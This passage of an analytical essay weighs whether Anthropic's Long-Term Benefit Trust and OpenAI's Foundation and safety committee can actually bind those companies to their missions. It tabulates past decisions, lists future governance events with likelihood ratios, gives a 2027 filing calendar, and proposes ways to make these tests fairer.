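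Cooperation with evaluators doesn't distinguish the two labs either. Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic went considerably further by giving six outsiders near-employee access, but its management could have done that without a Trust.

Withholding a model is less common, but companies without a mission structure have done it too. Meta declined to release its speech generator Voicebox in 2023 because of the risk of misuse. Much less money was at stake than with Mythos Preview, so the comparison explains only part of Anthropic's decision. Meta also postponed its large Behemoth model in 2025, reportedly because its performance was disappointing. To outsiders, such a delay could look much like one made for safety.

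The Pentagon dispute is the hardest case to reproduce at an ordinary company. Google decided in 2018 not to renew a military AI contract after thousands of employees protested. Its founders' extra votes protected it from investors, as Anthropic's founders' votes do now. But Google was not defying a government threat to its other business, so Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence about its leaders than Google's was. Both cases still suggest that determined founders and employees can produce this result without any trustees.

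Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, reaches a similarly mixed judgement. He grants in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company sometimes makes substantial sacrifices to do the right thing. He adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that circumstances sometimes compel its decisions in ways that are not obvious. The table applies the same questions to both companies and includes the OpenAI events from earlier sections.

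| Event | Cost to investors | Powerful opponent | Did a mission body act? | Would ordinary motives explain it? | Can outsiders check? | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | None | None known | Board approved it; Trust's view unknown | Yes | The text, but not the motive | Slightly against a binding mission |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, February 2026 | Potentially billions | US government; some investors wanted compromise | Not publicly | Only partly | Yes | Strong for sincerity, some for protection |
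| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unknown, probably substantial | None known | Trustees reportedly encouraged it | Largely | The restriction, but not the cost | Some sincerity; a hint of Trust influence |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Uncertain | None known | Not publicly | Partly | Very little | Modest for sincerity |
| OpenAI releases the Astra models, September and November 2026 | None | None known | Committee's part unknown | Yes | The release, but not the committee's reasons | Slightly against the committee's power |
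| OpenAI discloses agent misbehaviour, 2026 | Embarrassment and legal risk | None known | Not publicly | Mostly | Partly | Some candour |
| OpenAI's safety committee requests two delays, before May 2026 | Unknown | None, according to Kolter | Yes | Unknown | Only through testimony | The committee can act when nobody resists |
| OpenAI appoints Christiano, September 2026 | None directly | None known | Yes, the Foundation | Partly | Yes | Some willingness to hear dissent |
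| OpenAI postpones its listing, 2026 | Delayed returns | Some investors wanted an early listing | Not publicly | Yes | The date, but not the motive | Almost nothing |
| OpenAI's board dismisses and reinstates Altman, November 2023 | Very high | Microsoft, other investors and most staff | Yes, but it gave way | Yes, a breakdown in trust | Mostly | Strongly against protection under the old structure |

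## Governance events to watch and what each would show

Outsiders know of no powerful opponent to most of the decisions so far, so they still cannot tell who would win a serious dispute. Future events could show them more, and observers should decide now what each outcome would mean so that they don't adjust the standard once they know the result.

### Ten events and their readings

The table rates each outcome as evidence about sincerity (leaders believe in the mission), protection (investors cannot remove them for following it) or enforcement (somebody can make unwilling leaders follow it). Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio below 2, moderate evidence between 2 and 5, and strong evidence above 5. The scale is inverted for evidence against a claim, so strong evidence against it has a ratio below one-fifth. The ratings are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can write down their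 own before the event.

| Event | If it goes one way | If it goes the other way |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust tries to remove or replace a director over safety | The director goes, although the founders object: strong for enforcement | The director stays: strong against enforcement |
| Anthropic's nominating committee sends a Trust choice to the employees | Employees back the Trust: moderate for enforcement | Employees reject its choice: strong against enforcement |
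| The Trust's empty board seat | Filled before the first annual meeting: weak for enforcement | Still empty after the meeting: moderate against enforcement |
| The founders' share lapses | Anthropic stays as careful as before: moderate for enforcement | It becomes less careful without better safety evidence: moderate against enforcement |
| OpenAI's safety committee refuses a release that management wants | The release waits: strong for enforcement | The release goes ahead without new safety evidence: strong against enforcement |
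| OpenAI Group publishes the charter it will list with | It keeps all the Foundation's powers: weak for protection and enforcement | It drops or narrows one: strong against both |
| An attorney general goes to court to enforce the memorandum | The state wins: strong for enforcement from outside | The state loses: moderate against it |
| Either company's management proposes giving up PBC status | A mission body or its directors block the proposal: strong for enforcement | The proposal passes: strong against sincerity and enforcement |
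| A court decides a suit by an investor who wanted more profit | The directors win: weak for protection | The directors lose: strong against protection |
| A funder demands a veto over releases, leaders or a mission body | The company refuses and loses the money: strong for sincerity | The company accepts: strong against protection |

If a year passes without one of these events, the ratio for that row is usually close to 1. The empty seat is an exception because leaving it empty is one of the outcomes.

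### Disputes at Anthropic

A successful removal would answer the complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic has never shown the Trust can do something powerful people dislike. The reason for the removal would matter just as much. KSL reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the Trust. If the Trust replaced one of them shortly after the board had let through a model that safety staff opposed, it would be hard to explain the replacement by anything other than that decision. If he left because his other job had become too demanding, his departure would not be evidence of the Trust's power.

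If the nominating committee refuses a Trust candidate, that alone is moderate evidence that the Trust will choose people the founders don't want. The employees' vote would then show whether the Trust can get them onto the board. It would be the first test of Mowshowitz's view that the founders can overrule the Trust with the employees' help. This interpretation would not apply if the committee had an ordinary objection, such as the candidate owning shares in a competitor.

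Jay Kreps, whose resignation left a Trust seat empty, presumably had a conflict of interest, according to loops. Finding a qualified replacement without one could reasonably take months. Suppose a Trust willing to confront management would leave the seat empty until after the first annual meeting 10% of the time, and a passive Trust 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a willing Trust over a passive one would then be 0.33 if the seat were still empty and only 1.3 if it were filled, because even a passive Trust usually fills its seats.

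The founders' share will probably not lapse in 2027, since at least five of the seven founders would have to leave Anthropic first. If it does lapse, observers could compare Anthropic's decisions before and after. Continued caution would suggest that the structure matters, while a sudden fall in caution would suggest that the founders had been responsible for it. The comparison would be fairer over several releases, because new leaders might also face a different market. If Anthropic instead amended its charter to let the founders name successors, that would be moderate evidence against enforcement, because it would preserve the main source of control that competes with the Trust's.

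### Changes at OpenAI

A delay by OpenAI's safety committee would be informative only if management wanted to release the model. Zico Kolter has already testified to two delays that nobody resisted, so a third unopposed delay would add little evidence.

OpenAI Group's charter is easier to judge because anyone will be able to read it. Keeping all the Foundation's powers would be weak evidence of a binding mission, since removing any could lead to a dispute with two attorneys general just before a listing. A company with a binding mission might keep them all 98% of the time and a company without one 80% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Removing a power would be stronger evidence against a binding mission, with a ratio of 2% to 20%, or 0.1.

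A company could also weaken a power without formally removing it. Signs of this would include a narrow definition of "safety and security issues", a lower threshold for investors to remove directors, or a limit on which releases need the committee's approval. OpenAI's bylaws should settle whether dismissing Sam Altman really takes two-thirds of the non-employee directors.

Several investigations of OpenAI are unlikely to test its mission structure, because officials could investigate an ordinary company in the same way. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the House Oversight Committee is investigating the company, and ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before a listing. The Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

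California might instead sue to enforce the memorandum, for example by asking a court to order the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff. If the state won, it would show that an outsider can enforce part of the mission. It would also be evidence that the Foundation had failed to enforce that part itself, so observers should record the two findings separately.

### Votes, lawsuits and funders

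Anthropic's founders could supply the shareholder votes needed to abandon PBC status, but the Trust's four directors could stop the board from proposing the change. OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent. Neither company deserves much credit for keeping PBC status, because it places little burden on them.

Directors should win most suits over how they balanced profit and mission, because Delaware's standard is so generous. A win against an investor who wanted more profit is therefore weak evidence that PBC status protects the mission, but a loss would be alarming for anyone relying on that status. If an investor who thought the directors had neglected the mission sued and won, that would be strong evidence that the statute can enforce a mission, while a win for the directors in such a suit would show almost nothing.

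Funders often have vetoes over ordinary matters, such as borrowing that would rank ahead of their own loans, and those don't count. The nearest test is OpenAI's funding round, which EconoTimes reports is still open to more investors. If OpenAI's prospectus shows that it completed the round without giving anyone a veto over safety or the Foundation, that would be weak evidence of protection, because investors may never have asked for one and were putting in a small sum compared with the company's value.

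### Where the evidence would appear

A listed American company must disclose many governance events. Each filing has gaps, however, and OpenAI will not have to make most of these filings until it goes public.

| Document | When it appears | What it would reveal | What it could omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, the SEC's current report | Usually within four business days of an event | Directors joining or leaving, charter changes, vote results, major contracts | The Trust's reason for removing a director without alleging misconduct |
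| Proxy statement | Before a shareholder meeting | Candidates for the board, executive pay, shareholder proposals, a proposal to give up PBC status | Candidates whom the nominating committee rejected in private |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Within 90 days of the year's end for a new filer | Important lawsuits, new risks, material contracts | Contract terms that the company blacks out |
| Benefit statement | At least every two years, to shareholders | How the board rates its own work on the mission | Anything the board chose not to measure |
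| Notice to an attorney general | 21 days before the Foundation consents to certain changes | A plan to change OpenAI's mission or the Foundation's control | Everything, to the public, unless the state or the company releases it |

Form 8-K is the most useful of these for board disputes. When a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director sends about it. Such a resignation could therefore reveal more than a removal by the Trust. If the Trust declines to re-elect a director, the first public sign may be that the director's name is missing from the proxy statement.

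An 8-K would probably report the result of an employee vote too, because employees would vote as holders of Class E shares. But if the Trust withdrew its candidate to avoid that vote, outsiders might never learn that the committee had objected. The rules for directors do not cover trustees, so a trustee's departure could go unreported for months unless Anthropic announced it.

No disclosure form is designed for reporting a safety committee's refusal to approve a model. If OpenAI were listed, it might have to disclose a refusal that seriously affected its finances, but it could describe the refusal as a change of schedule. Until OpenAI is listed, the public would have to learn of a refusal from an announcement, a leak or testimony.

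### A calendar for 2027

The first dates come from MarketWatch, which took the share-sale schedule from Anthropic's prospectus. The annual report deadline is later than it is for most large listed companies because Anthropic's registration statement classifies the company as a "non-accelerated filer".

| Date | Event | Status | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million Anthropic shares become available to sell | Known | Departures of safety staff compared with other staff |
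| January 5, January 19 and February 2 | Another 303 million, 353 million and 353 million shares | Known | The same |
| January | Planned end of Anthropic's training delay | Announced | Whether it waits longer, and which standard it says it missed |
| February or March | Anthropic's 2026 results; 1.7 billion more shares two trading days later | Estimated | Forecasts that leave no room for a delay |
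| March 31 | Anthropic's first annual report | Usual deadline | Funders' terms, lawsuits, changes to the trust agreement |
| April to June | Anthropic's first proxy statement and annual meeting | Estimated | The empty seat, and bonuses tied to launch dates |
| By early June | OpenAI's public registration statement | Estimated | The Foundation's powers, the bylaws, the safety committee's contract |
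| By June 30 | OpenAI's listing | Company's expectation | Changes between the first prospectus and the final charter |
| June and October | First one-year terms of Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs as trustees end | Estimated | Whether they stay, and who fills the fifth place |
| Late October | OpenAI Group's first benefit statement | Estimated | Whether the board sets goals it could fail |
| November | Buyers from Anthropic's offering complete a year of ownership | Known | Proposals for the 2028 meeting |

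The June 6 date for OpenAI's registration statement assumes that OpenAI matches Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its filing, and June 6 is 24 days before June 30. Another postponement would move these dates, but it should count as roughly neutral evidence about OpenAI's mission governance unless OpenAI also gives up revenue or names a safety standard it has to meet.

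Nasdaq's rules would allow Anthropic to wait until the end of 2027 to hold its annual meeting. If the company hasn't scheduled one by June 30, observers should treat that date as the deadline for filling the empty seat, so that a late meeting doesn't delay the test.

OpenAI Group's benefit statement should be due two years after the October 2025 restructuring. Only shareholders may see it unless OpenAI has listed by then or chooses to publish it.

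### Two readers and one blocked release

Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI's management says a model is ready, the safety committee refuses to approve it, and the dispute becomes public. An optimist starts with odds of 2:1 (67%) that the committee can make management wait, and a sceptic starts with odds of 1:9 (10%).

Before they know the result, they agree on rough figures. If the committee has real power, management will delay the release 90% of the time. If it doesn't, management will still delay it 15% of the time, perhaps because it fears bad publicity. A delay therefore has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the committee having real power. If management releases the model anyway, the ratio is 10% to 85%, or about 0.12.

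| | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 67% | 10% | 57 points |
| The release waits | 92% | 40% | 52 points |
| Management releases the model | 19% | 1% | 18 points |

A victory for the committee would change the sceptic's mind considerably, but the two readers would still disagree almost as much. The optimist's odds would still be 18 times the sceptic's, as they were at the start. A defeat would leave their percentages much closer, because both would then think the committee was probably powerless.

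A second victory would strengthen the evidence if it were independent of the first, for instance if it concerned a different model and came under a new chief executive. With another likelihood ratio of 6, the optimist's estimate would rise to 99% and the sceptic's to 80%.

The readers could also end up further apart if they disagreed about what had happened. The sceptic might suspect that OpenAI had too little computing capacity to serve the new model and was glad to wait. If the sceptic thought a powerless committee would appear to win 60% of such disputes, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the sceptic would move from 10% to 14%. The optimist would still move to 92%, widening the gap to 78 points.

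To prevent this, they would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would rule out a staged dispute. A dated internal plan showing that management had reserved enough capacity for the launch would be enough, and so would minutes of executives arguing against the delay. Outsiders currently have no reliable way to get either.

### What would make the test fairer

Publishing the rules is the easiest improvement. Anthropic has already filed its trust agreement, but it should promise to publish any amendments promptly, because an outdated copy would not reliably show the Trust's powers. It should also release the voting agreement that loops asked for, if it hasn't already. OpenAI could publish the contract that gives its safety committee an approval right, along with the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority.

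Companies might object that publishing detailed rules would show executives how to get around them, for example by calling a release a "test". But executives, unlike outsiders, can already read these documents. The risk of lawsuits over technical breaches is a better objection. It could justify removing sensitive security details, but hardly justifies hiding who has to approve a release.

A record of disagreements would be more valuable and harder to get. The Trust and OpenAI's safety committee could log each request they make, management's first answer and the final result, then publish the totals every year. For example, a committee might report that it made seven requests, and that management accepted four immediately and two after an argument, while the committee withdrew the other. Outsiders would then know how many requests failed as well as how many succeeded, which would correct much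 of the bias in a company's own list of sacrifices.

Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, used to run the Federal Reserve, which keeps such a record. It names the officials who dissent from its interest-rate decisions and publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years. The Fed's experience also supports the main objection to such a record. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that Fed officials voiced less disagreement in meetings after learning in 1993 that transcripts would become public. Trustees and executives might move their real arguments to private calls, or stage small disputes to improve the totals.

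Annual totals without names would reduce the first problem. An outside evaluator with access to the full log could look for the second by checking whether the disputes mattered. METR already has unusual access at Anthropic, though its expertise is in AI systems rather than corporate governance. Neither measure would help if people stopped putting disputes in writing.

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University, doubts that better-documented structures would be enough. Lévesque's report, *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies do, and its third part covers ways to enforce their missions. In *Coming Soon*, a preview of the report, Lévesque (2026) argues that structures meant to balance commercial and public goals "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that approaching IPOs make this worse.

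That claim can be tested. If OpenAI's safety committee delayed a profitable model for three months against management's wishes while the company was trying to raise money, the claim would be wrong in at least one important case. If a funder obtained a veto over the committee, the claim would be much more plausible.

Google also provides a comparison because its parent, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit company. If safety delays are equally common there, they are poor evidence for the value of a trust or a foundation. The comparison needs care, because Google can fund AI research from advertising and its founders also have extra votes. Applying the same readings to all three companies would still be useful.

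The test is fairer when someone outside the company can enforce its mission. California can do this under its memorandum with OpenAI, but no state has an equivalent power over Anthropic. Delaware could create one by letting its attorney general sue when a public benefit corporation's directors ignore the public benefit in their charter. The attorney general could then act for people harmed by a company's neglect of its mission.

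The official might have a different idea of the public's interest. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the federal government treated its caution as a threat to national security. An attorney general who agreed with the government could have used such a law to argue that Anthropic was neglecting the public by refusing to help the military. A narrower law could let the state enforce only specific promises, such as filling a Trust seat within six months or publishing a risk report before each major release. Officials would then have less room to act on their politics, but companies might respond by making fewer promises.
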